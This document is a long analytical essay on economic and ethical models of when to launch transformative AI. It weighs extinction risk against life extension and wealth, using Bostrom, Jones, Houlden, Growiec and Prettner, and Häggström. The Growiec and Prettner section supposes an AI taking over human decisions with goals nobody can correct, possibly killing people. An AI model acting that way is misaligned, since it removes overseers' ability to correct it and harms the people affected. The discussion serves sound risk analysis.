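Each row of the table below assigns invented probabilities to three possible results of a successful launch: life is not extended, which leaves people with 40 more years; life is extended modestly, by 20 years; or ageing stops, which leaves people with an average of 1,400 more years. The gain is the increase above the 40-year baseline, or above 18.2 years with discounting.

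| Chance of no extension / 20 extra years / 1,400 years | Expected years | Share of the gain from the 1,400-year case | Expected years, discounted at 3% | Share of the discounted gain from the 1,400-year case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 456 | 98% | 23.8 | 77% |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 184 | 94% | 20.9 | 53% |
| 59% / 40% / 1% | 62 | 63% | 19.6 | 10% |

In the first row, the 1,400-year case supplies 420 of the 456 expected years. Even with a probability of 1%, it supplies most of the undiscounted gain. Unless that probability is very small, the expected number of years is roughly 1,400 multiplied by the chance that medicine stops ageing. Researchers have very little evidence about that chance. They have lengthened the lives of worms and rats but have no comparable result in people, and nobody has seen what a superintelligence could do in biology. A probability between 10% and 50%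 seems defensible if the launch produces a superintelligence, and a lower one if the AI is only as important as the industrial revolution.

Bostrom's main calculations use 1,400 years without any such probability, so they overstate the expected years by a factor of about three in the first row and more than seven in the second. The error is much smaller for someone who discounts at 3%, or who values the later years of a very long life less for other reasons. At that rate, the figure falls only from 32.6 to 23.8 in the first row and to 20.9 in the second. But the expected gain from a successful launch is then also small, and in the last row it is worth less than a year and a half of extra life.

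## Comparing the quality of life before and after

Years after a launch could be much better or much worse than years now, so the sum needs values for the quality weights q0 and q1. Health economists have methods for setting such weights, but they developed them for familiar illnesses.

### Setting the weights

One common method is the time trade-off, in which interviewers ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a particular condition. If someone answers six, the condition gets a weight of 0.6. Conditions that people consider worse than being dead get negative weights. The original British weights for the EQ-5D, a widely used health questionnaire, went down to −0.59. The scale stops at full health, so it has no weights for a life better than that.

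Life-satisfaction surveys cover more than health. They typically ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the world average is between 5 and 6. Suppose the average is 5 now and would be 10 after a launch. Life would then be twice as good only if the zero point, below which a year of life is worse than none, is a rating of 0. But 0 usually stands for the worst possible life, and a life might stop being worth living well above that. If the zero point is 2, subtracting it from each rating gives weights of 3 and 8, so a year after the launch counts about 2.7 times as much as a year now. If it is 4, the weights are 1 and 6, and the ratio is 6.

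Bostrom uses ratios of 2 and 10 to show how the best launch date responds to quality. Both are assumed rather than measured, since nobody has lived through a launch. He calls a ratio of 2 a "small quality difference", but on the satisfaction scale it means that everyone gives their life the highest possible rating, unless the zero point is above 0. A ratio of 10 would require a zero point of about 4.4. This would imply that people who now rate their lives at 4 have lives not worth living, and many of them would surely disagree.

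### How much wealth improves a year of life

Nobody can measure q1 as a whole, but economists can estimate the value of one part of it, greater wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. He supposes that people can run an advanced AI for as long as they choose. Each year of running it raises consumption, the goods and services people use, by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the risk figure for illustration. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever.

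To compare the growth with the risk, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Average consumption there is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% risk of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. A 10% rise in consumption outweighs that, so people should turn the AI on. As they get richer, though, extra money matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Once it is worth ten years of consumption, the risk from another year of AI cancels out the gain, and they should stop.

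How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, utility (the measure of well-being) is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being never rises above a fixed ceiling. With average US consumption today as c = 1 and death as zero, Jones's assumptions give these values for a year of life:

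- γ = 1: 6 + ln(c)
- γ = 2: 7 − 1/c
- γ = 3: 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

With logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, with a risk of 2%. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from even the first year is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and they should never turn the AI on, whichever formula is right.

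All three formulas equal 6 for a year of life today, so dividing each by 6 gives the ratio q1/q0 that wealth alone would produce.

| Consumption compared with today | Ratio if γ = 1 | Ratio if γ = 2 | Ratio if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 10 times | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| 55 times | 1.67 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 times | 2.15 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Infinite | No limit | 1.17 | 1.08 |

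Even with logarithmic utility, consumption would have to rise 400-fold to reach Bostrom's "small" ratio of 2. If γ is 2 or more, no amount of wealth would be enough. Someone who uses that ratio must expect most of the improvement to come from something else, such as better health or new kinds of experience.

It is hard to know which value of γ to use. In surveys across countries, average life satisfaction rises by roughly the same amount each time income doubles, which fits logarithmic utility (γ = 1). But those surveys can't show what would happen at 55 times the American level. Logarithmic utility also implies that if AI could deliver infinite consumption, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds this unappealing, which is partly why he prefers values above 1.

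People with different incomes would also make different choices, even though they would all face the same launch. If γ is 2, a year of life for someone with half the average US consumption is worth only 2.5 years of their own consumption. They should accept the AI with a 2% yearly risk, which the average American should refuse. Someone with twice the average consumption should refuse even a 1% yearly risk.

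### Why longer lives justify more risk

Jones's second model includes the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Society either adopts AI permanently, facing the extinction risk once, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

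| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay flat, that gain would justify a risk of up to about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% would, after discounting, bring half of the gain anyway, so the limit is 7.1%.

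Halving mortality makes a much larger difference because it adds years of life, which is also what extinction takes away. Extra years don't lose their value as people get richer. In Jones's model, halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, or from 50 discounted years to about 67 at his effective discount rate of 1%. Even if consumption never rose, the longer life would justify a 25% risk of extinction. When γ is 2 or 3, then, better medicine, rather than greater wealth, justifies nearly all of the risk worth accepting.

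The 25% would also hold for one person who discounts their own future at 1% a year, but Jones counts people born later too. When he gives the future more weight, the limit for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same. If mortality halves, it rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would also live longer. Part of that increase comes from population growth, because he keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In another example, he fixes the number of births instead, and doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a 50% risk if future years are not discounted.

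All these limits depend on the starting value of six years of consumption. Economists usually estimate the value of life from how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. These estimates may not apply to a one-in-four chance of dying, let alone to everyone dying.

### Adding ordinary growth and a pause

Jones's first model has no growth while the AI is off, and neither of his models lets people make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds both. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, people lose less by turning the AI off. In the case that changes most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case it is no longer worth turning on. The effect is small when AI makes the economy grow much faster than 2%.

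Houlden then considers a six-month pause for safety research before an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It improves expected welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, while losses are around 0.4%.

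A high γ makes people more cautious about AI, but it also means a pause does less good, because they would run the AI for only a short time anyway and a slightly lower yearly risk would save few lives. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but reported in August 2025 that the code had missed the true optimum and that, with corrected code, some pauses do turn out to be worthwhile. All these calculations treat delayed growth as the only downside of waiting and leave out the people who would die before AI could lengthen their lives.

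### When building AI is never worth it

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower limits than Jones. They consider futures in which transformative AI never arrives, arrives while people keep making the important decisions, or takes over those decisions. They think a takeover is necessary for explosive growth because human decisions would slow the economy down. In their scenarios, people die out after a takeover if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or if the goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If arrival, takeover, bad initial goals and uncorrectable goals each have a probability of one half, the chance of doom is 19%.

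To compare these futures, they add up the utility of humanity's consumption over time, discounted and multiplied by the chance that humanity is still alive. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year after a takeover. A planner acting for humanity should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, or certain extinction at least 196 years after the takeover. These limits are nearly equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.28% of the value of an endless future. If the danger instead keeps rising with consumption, the planner should never build the AI.

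Growiec and Prettner's acceptable immediate risk is 45% with logarithmic utility but about 0.001% when γ is 2, far below Jones's 4.9% for the same γ. Much of this gap comes from how well off people are at the start. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at subsistence, the minimum people need to survive, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. When γ is 1.5, life today is then within half a percent of the best that any amount of wealth could provide, so growth can add almost nothing. If present consumption were 50 times subsistence instead, the acceptable risk for that γ would be 8.8% rather than 0.28%. Their tables vary growth, discounting and γ but not this starting level, so the very low acceptable risks are less secure than they look.

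They also calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year. In an economy growing at 30% a year, this would set living standards back by about seven years. People would be very poor at first but would return to today's standard of living after seven years. That makes the figure less absurd than it sounds, provided the growth happens.

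These calculations don't include longer lives, although Growiec and Prettner accept that lower mortality would strengthen the case for building AI. Their "never" is therefore a judgement about trading extinction risk for wealth, and it doesn't settle whether a much longer life would be worth the risk.

### Surviving a bad outcome

Humanity could also survive a launch but be worse off. Growiec and Prettner mention people losing their power and sense of purpose, or suffering under AI rule, but no life in their calculation is worth less than being dead. Bostrom likewise gives life after launch a positive weight. Both calculations therefore treat extinction as the worst possible outcome.

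People might live comfortably even under an AI they couldn't overrule. How much this loss of control should lower q1 depends on how much they value governing themselves. Even an AI that tried to promote human welfare might harm many people. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI maximising total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might keep the population small, possibly by killing people.

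Suppose that if humanity survives, there is an 80% chance that each year is twice as good as a year now (q1 = 2). In the remaining 20%, people live under a regime so cruel that each year is as bad as a present year is good (q1 = −1). The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. If q1 in the bad outcome were −3, the average would be 1, no better than life today. If it were −8, the average would be zero, and surviving the launch would have no expected value. Most people who have lived under dictatorships seem to have found their lives worth living, so even −1 means a life much worse than under an ordinary dictatorship.

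This average assumes that people live equally long in both outcomes. If everyone lives 1,400 years, the expected total is 1,960 quality-adjusted life-years. If people under the cruel regime live only 40 years, the total rises to 2,232. Medicine that stops ageing makes good outcomes much better and bad ones much worse, so it is safest to multiply each weight by the number of years in that outcome before averaging.

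### Whether the present is good once animals count

Most people want to go on living, so a positive q0 is a reasonable assumption for humans. The assumption is less obvious if animals count too. Bostrom mentions widespread animal suffering as part of the world without superintelligence, but leaves it out of his calculation.

Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens raised in crowded sheds. At any moment there are about four farmed land animals for every person. If a person's year has a weight of 1 and each animal's year has a weight of −0.25, the four animals' suffering cancels out the person's welfare. This calculation leaves out farmed fish and wild animals, which are far more numerous. Many wild species produce hundreds or thousands of young, most of which die soon after birth. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used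 an evolutionary model to argue that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment.

In 2019, however, Ng and Zach Groff published a correction. With an error in the model fixed, it no longer showed whether suffering or enjoyment was greater. Researchers also don't know whether most insects feel anything, or how much an animal suffers if it dies within minutes of hatching. The evidence that many farmed chickens have bad lives is much stronger. But wild animals are so numerous that, given the uncertainty about them, we don't know whether the overall total is positive or negative.

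If the total is negative, the ratio q1/q0 becomes misleading, and the calculation has to use the weights themselves. Weights of −1 before launch and 2 after it have the same ratio as 1 and −2, although the first launch makes life good and the second makes it terrible. With a negative total, each year of waiting would add to the harm, but that alone wouldn't justify an early launch. AI might make animal-free meat so cheap that factory farming ended, or it might help farmers raise even more animals. Human extinction would end farming but might leave wild animals as they are.

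On the person-affecting view, animals have little effect on the best launch date, even if their suffering matters as much as ours. A chicken raised for meat typically lives about six weeks, so almost none of the farmed chickens alive today would still be alive if transformative AI launched just a year from now.

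## Finding the highest extinction risk worth accepting, and for whom

Suppose that people had only two options, to launch transformative AI today or never to launch it. If nobody ever launches it, the average person has 1/m0 years left at quality q0, worth q0/m0 in total. A launch today gives that person q1/m1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so its expected value is (1 − p) × q1/m1. Launching is the better option when

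(1 − p) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. The fraction in it is the lowest chance of success that makes the launch worthwhile. With 40 years left before launch, 1,400 after it and no change in quality, that chance is 40/1,400, or 2.9%, so the break-even risk is 97.1%. Bostrom calculates the break-even risk for three quality ratios and two lifespans.

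| Quality ratio (q1/q0) | Break-even risk if people then live 1,400 years | Break-even risk if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Quality matters a great deal if a successful launch adds only 20 years, but it hardly affects the answer if the launch adds many centuries, because the extra length alone then justifies almost any risk. The high ratios are hard to justify, though, because on Jones's formula with γ at 2, no amount of wealth raises the ratio above 1.17, which gives a break-even risk of 43% in the 60-year case.

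The 97% figure also depends on medicine being certain to stop ageing. If there is a 10% chance of that and a 40% chance of 20 extra years, the expected lifespan is 184 years and the break-even risk is 78%. If the chance of stopping ageing is only 1%, the break-even risk falls to 35%. Discounting makes a bigger difference. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count as 32.6 and 40 years as 18.2, so the break-even risk is 44% even if medicine is certain to stop ageing. With the earlier 10% and 40% chances, it is 13%.

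### What a 97% threshold means

If a launch has a 34 in 35 chance of killing everyone that day and a 1 in 35 chance of letting everyone live another 1,400 years on average, expected remaining life is 40 years, the same as if nobody ever launched. A break-even risk of 97% means only that these two averages are equal. It is not an estimate of the actual risk, and a risk below it isn't necessarily worth taking, because waiting for a safer launch might be better.

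Bostrom suggests that the highest tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, could be "plausibly as high as 100%", because such an AI might not kill everyone. A risk that high is tolerable only if the survivors get much longer or better lives. If they lived the 40 years they would have had anyway, at the same quality, launching an AI that was certain to be misaligned would bring no benefit, and any chance of death would make it worse than never launching.

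Bostrom, in a footnote, also reads p more loosely as the expected share of the population that dies at launch. One critic of the paper objected to this reading. It makes a 97% chance of extinction equivalent to a deal in which 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that deal monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the deal leaves about 250 million survivors who could have children. The critic concluded that people who reject the deal should also reject the gamble.

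In his reply, he said that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on the basis of this model. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level, and it leaves out fairness and the possibility that extra years matter less in a very long life. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance. The deal would also leave some people dead and others with enormous lifespans, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

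The reply's arithmetic is correct, but the objection doesn't depend on the 97% figure. At a risk of 5%, the equivalent deal would kill about 410 million people so that everyone else could live longer, and most people would reject that too. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance also does little to excuse whoever decides to launch, since they would knowingly be imposing the risk. The objection shows that most people's morality includes more than expected years of life, so a risk could be well below break-even and still be wrong to take.

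### Risk aversion over lifespan

The calculation so far counts 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Few people value their own lives that way. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and that people might refuse even if winning also brought them $10,000 or an extra year of life.

He models this reluctance by raising the number of years to a power below 1. Health economists' estimates of the exponent typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then about 14 times as good as one of 40, and the break-even risk is 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or 93%. The drop from 97% looks small, but the required chance of success has risen from 2.9% to 7.2%. (The formula uses average lifespans. With constant hazards, the variation around those averages doesn't affect the result,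 because it lowers the value of both options by the same proportion.)

An exponent of 0.74 still implies a high tolerance for risk, since someone with that exponent would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life. A more cautious person who would accept at most a 10% risk for the same gain has an exponent of about 0.15, and their break-even risk for 1,400 years is 42%. An exponent estimated from choices about ordinary lifespans also may not hold for centuries of extra life.

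Other people might care about living out a normal lifespan but very little about any years after that. Suppose someone counts the next 40 years in full and each later year as a hundredth of a year. If we treat the average lifespans as exact, 1,400 years are worth 40 + 1,360 × 0.01, or 53.6 years. The break-even risk is then 25%.

| How the person values extra years | Break-even risk, 1,400 years | Break-even risk, 60 years |
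|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Exponent of 0.85 | 95% | 29% |
| Exponent of 0.74 | 93% | 26% |
| Exponent of 0.65 | 90% | 23% |
| Would risk at most 10% to double their remaining life | 42% | 6% |
| Years after the next 40 count for a tenth | 77% | 5% |
| Years after the next 40 count for a hundredth | 25% | 0.5% |

Bostrom's exponents barely change the conclusion in the 1,400-year case, but the preferences in the last three rows change it much more. Better quality of life would partly offset that change. If a launch doubled the quality of the next 40 years, the break-even risk would be at least 50%, however little the person cared about the years after that.

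### Age, health and wealth

Forty years is an average. A 20-year-old might have 60 years left and an 80-year-old nine. The next table replaces the 40 with each person's own remaining years, again counting every year equally.

| Person | Years left without a launch | Break-even risk if a launch gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if a launch adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 60 | 95.7% | 25% |
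| 80-year-old | 9 | 99.4% | 69% |
| Someone with a terminal illness | 1 | 99.9% | 95% |

If medicine stops ageing, all three should accept almost any risk, and their ages make little difference. If it adds only 20 years, a launch with a 40% risk would be a good bet for the 80-year-old but a bad one for the 20-year-old. The 80-year-old's break-even risk of 69% is somewhat too high, because medicine that added 20 years to a young person's life would add fewer to an old person's. If it gave everyone the death rates of people 20 years younger, the 80-year-old would have about 22 years left instead of 29, and would break even at a 59% risk.

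Discounting widens the gap between the risks that young and old people should accept, even if medicine stops ageing. At 3% a year, a 20-year-old's remaining 60 years are worth about 28 and an 80-year-old's remaining nine are worth about eight, compared with 32.6 for a life of 1,400 years. The 20-year-old should then accept a risk of at most 15%, and the 80-year-old up to 76%. These figures treat the 60 and nine years as exact, which is more accurate for a 20-year-old than assuming the same risk of death every year.

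If the choice is between launching now and never launching, Bostrom's own formulas imply that a higher discount rate always lowers the break-even risk, because the extra years come last. Yet he lists people with high discount rates, along with the old, the sick and the poor, among those who should generally want an earlier launch. A high discount rate favours an earlier launch only if people are choosing between launch dates and if life after launch would be much better.

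Poor health makes a launch more attractive even for someone who isn't dying. Consider a person with 40 years left and a chronic illness that reduces the quality of each year to 0.6 of a healthy year. If a launch would cure the illness and add 20 years, the break-even risk is 1 − (0.6 × 40)/60, or 60%. For a healthy person with 40 years left who would also gain 20, it is 33%.

Poorer people also have less to lose and more to gain. On Jones's formula with γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 to an average American and 5 to someone who consumes half as much. Suppose a launch would raise both people's consumption to ten times the present American average, where a year is worth 6.9, and extend their remaining lives from 40 years to 60. The average American should then accept an extinction risk of up to 42%, and the poorer person up to 52%. The formula breaks down for the very poor, because it implies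 that life on less than a seventh of average American consumption is worse than death. Many people who live on that little would disagree.

Bostrom says people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because their life expectancy at birth is so much lower, by more than 25 years in the most extreme comparisons. All of this assumes that the benefits of a launch reach them.

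### Priority for the worse off

When people's interests conflict, someone has to decide how much weight each person gets. Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and are less able to wait.

But it isn't obvious whether old people are worse off than young ones. They have fewer years left, and if that makes them worse off, their interests get more weight and the acceptable risk rises. The acceptable risk falls if we also count the years they have already had as good fortune. Bostrom rejects counting those past years. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of a genetic disease, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger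 claim.

He finds it more plausible to compare the total length of each life, which gives the two patients equal claims. In rich countries, people aged about 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from more decades of medical progress and people much older than 80 have already outlived almost everyone. Far more people are younger than 80 than older, so this approach also gives more weight to the old and favours an earlier launch. In poor countries the pattern is less clear because many infants die.

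The weights given to different age groups may matter less than this debate suggests. If a population is half 20-year-olds and half 80-year-olds, and a launch would add 20 years to everyone's life, the break-even extinction risk is 37% with equal weights, 43% if the old count twice, and 32% if the young count twice. Doubling the weight of 80-year-olds would have less effect in the real population, where they are a small minority.

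Those weights depend on how people would fare without a launch. A prioritarian could instead judge people by the lives they end up with. A 20-year-old who dies at launch has had a short life, so preventing that death gets a lot of weight. Suppose the value of a life is the square root of its total length. In the same population, people reach 80 and 89 if nobody launches, 100 and 109 after a successful launch, and 20 and 80 if the launch fails. The break-even risk then falls from 37% to 29%. Giving priority to the worse off can therefore support either more or less caution.

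The "full cup" view supports much more. On this view, dying well before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little to a life that is already full. Most 20-year-olds will reach 70 anyway. In the age-based model used earlier, they can expect to live about 47.5 of the next 50 years without a launch, and about 49 with a launch if medicine stops ageing. If only those years count, and quality stays the same, a 20-year-old should accept an extinction risk of up to about 3%. An 80-year-old has nothing to gain or lose. Prioritarians who hold this view would also give extra weight to the young, who might still miss a full life.

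Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the conditions that usually accompany it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If people and their friends stayed young and healthy, he sees no reason for life to lose its value at 70. He also cites *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (1998), in which Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues asked patients how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance.

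This is good evidence that very old people still value their lives, even in hospital. It is weaker evidence about a life of 1,400 years, because the patients were trading months. Someone can reject the idea that life is full at 70 and still think the tenth century of life would matter less than the first.

### Concern for relatives

Many people would trade some of their own years for those of their family. An 80-year-old who would accept a 69% extinction risk for herself might have a 20-year-old grandson whose limit is 25%. If she cares about his years as much as her own, she should add the two lives together, which lowers her limit to 37%. If he cares equally about her years, his limit rises to 37% too.

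Bostrom thinks these effects roughly cancel out across the population, because people love their parents and grandparents as well as their children and grandchildren. It is also unclear whether old or young people have more friends who care about them. If prioritarians give the old more weight, they indirectly give more weight to the younger relatives old people care about. This slightly favours a later launch, an effect he calls subtle.

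Adding up years can't capture everything people want for their families. Without a launch, the grandmother will probably die decades before her grandson. A failed launch would kill them both on the same day. Some people would find this much worse than the total years lost implies, because they want above all for their children and grandchildren to outlive them.

### What people want and whether they have agreed

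Häggström objects that most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in Bostrom's model. He expects that an average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he can't support paternalism that carries a large risk of killing everyone.

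A person's first reaction to such a strange question is weak evidence of what they would want after thinking about it. Heart patients might also recoil from an operation with a 10% risk of death until a doctor explained what would happen without it. Working out what people stand to gain can help them form a preference without overriding it. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom defended the person-affecting calculation in a similar way, as one part of a more complex moral view. He does not claim that the calculation is correct on its own.

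But Häggström's objection remains strong when people care about more than their own lives. The calculation can include a wish for humanity to survive. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life, and humanity would certainly survive without a launch. Never launching is then worth 80 years to them. A successful launch is worth 1,440 years if medicine stops ageing, which gives a break-even risk of 94%, and 100 years if medicine adds 20 years, which gives a break-even risk of 20%. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much, the break-even risks fall to 76% and 4%.

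How common such a wish is depends on how researchers ask about it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Most did not think the deaths of the last 20% made a greater difference than the deaths of the first 80%, but most did when told to assume that survivors would have an extremely good future.

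People can also choose a risk limit directly. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest extinction risk from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes that AI could save humanity from other dangers. Someone who had 40 years left and cared only about their own lifespan should accept a 2% risk in exchange for ten extra months of life. A limit that low makes sense only for a person who expects very little from AI, is very averse to risk, or cares about much more than their own years.

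Häggström declines to give his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a limit separately to each new AI model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. The break-even risk is also a limit on the total risk, so it shouldn't be applied to each model separately either.

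Häggström's other objection is the lack of consent. He accepts that the medical rule of informed consent can't apply directly, because it would give each of eight billion people a veto and so stop nearly all large projects, including those behind most of our present wealth. He asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but no country has held such an election.

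The best reply is that delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Suppose the risk is 40% and a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. People with fewer than 30 years left would gain from launching, while those with more would lose. If the younger group outvoted the older one, many old people would die without the treatment they wanted. If the older group won, it would impose a 40% risk of death on people who voted against it.

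This reply shows that a vote can't give everyone what they want, but it doesn't make consent unnecessary. Nobody imposes the deaths from old age that happen during a delay, whereas a failed launch would kill people because of a decision by a company or government. Many people think this difference matters even when the number of years lost is the same. A majority vote would still leave some people facing a risk they had refused, but it would give the decision far more legitimacy than a company's private judgement that the odds were good enough.

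## Choosing a date when waiting lowers the risk

A break-even risk only settles whether launching now is better than never launching. People could also launch later, once researchers have had time to make the technology safer. Bostrom's timing model looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. It uses the general sum, but counts every year as equally good and lets the risk at launch fall over time as p0 × e^(−rt):

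E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt)) / m1

E(t) is highest where its slope is zero, which gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and researchers remove 5% of the remaining risk each year, so r is 0.0513. With Bostrom's mortality figures of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.0763 / 0.0243, or 1.57. Its natural logarithm is 0.45, and dividing that by r gives a wait of 8.8 years.

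| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance of being alive at launch | Total expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| In 5 years | 39% | 88% | 762 |
| In 8.8 years | 32% | 80% | 774 |
| In 13 years | 26% | 72% | 763 |
| In 20 years | 18% | 61% | 713 |
| In 40 years | 6% | 37% | 507 |

Even on the best date, the launch has almost a one in three chance of killing everyone. Waiting 40 years would cut that to 6%, but by then 63% of the people now alive would have died of other causes. In the model, those deaths are just as bad as deaths at launch.

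Any launch date between five and 13 years from now gives a total within about 1.5% of the maximum, so choosing exactly 8.8 years matters little. Waiting almost 22 years would reduce a person's expected years by only a tenth and halve the risk at launch to 16%.

### The value of one more year

The same answer can be reached by asking whether to wait one more year. Suppose the technology is ready and launching it now carries a risk p. Waiting harms the people who die during the year, but only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is m0 × (1 − p) × 1/m1 years. On the other side, people live through the year itself, and the lower risk at the end of it is worth r × p × 1/m1 years. Multiplying everything by m1 gives a simple rule. Wait if

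r × p > m0 × (1 − p) − m1

The left-hand side is how much the next year of research would reduce the risk, in probability. At first in the example, a year of research would remove about 2.5 percentage points of risk, and anything above 1.2 points justifies waiting. Both sides equal 1.6 points after 8.8 years, which is the time to launch.

Solving the rule for p gives a launch threshold, the risk at or below which people should stop waiting:

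p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

In the example, the threshold is a 32% risk. It doesn't depend on today's risk or on when the technology becomes available, so even if transformative AI is ten years away, people should still launch it once the risk falls to 32%. If researchers have reduced the risk to 30% by the time it arrives, it is best not to pause at all. If the risk is still 40%, the best pause is about four and a half years.

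The threshold depends heavily on how fast safety improves, as these calculations from the formula show.

| Share of risk removed per year | Launch threshold | Best wait if risk today is 20% | If 50% | If 80% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
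| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The waits agree with Bostrom's own table except in one cell. For a 95% risk and 1% progress he prints 14.3 years, the same as for 80%, but his formula gives 31.4.)

Without safety progress, waiting can't improve the odds, so the threshold is the same 97% break-even risk as in the choice between now and never. Faster progress lowers the threshold but also brings the risk down to it sooner, so the longest waits come at moderate rates of progress. If the risk is 50% today, the longest wait that any rate of progress justifies is about 9.6 years, which occurs if researchers remove 7 or 8% of the risk a year.

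On the total view, the yearly loss from waiting comes mainly from the background extinction risk s rather than from the deaths of individuals. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses s to set the date.

The recommended launch date stays the same as time passes, even if the average survivor always has 40 years left. If the formula gives a wait of 8.8 years now, it would give 7.8 years next year, because the risk would have fallen to 47.5% by then. People might still put the launch off each time the date arrived. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Discounting could explain the swimmer's hesitation only at a rate of around 50% a minute.

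### Which death rate to use

The model's short waits depend on its 2.5% death rate, because the loss from waiting one more year is almost proportional to that rate. With a risk of 20% today and 10% safety progress, the best wait is about eight months at the model's death rate, but about 11 years at the actual rate of 0.76%.

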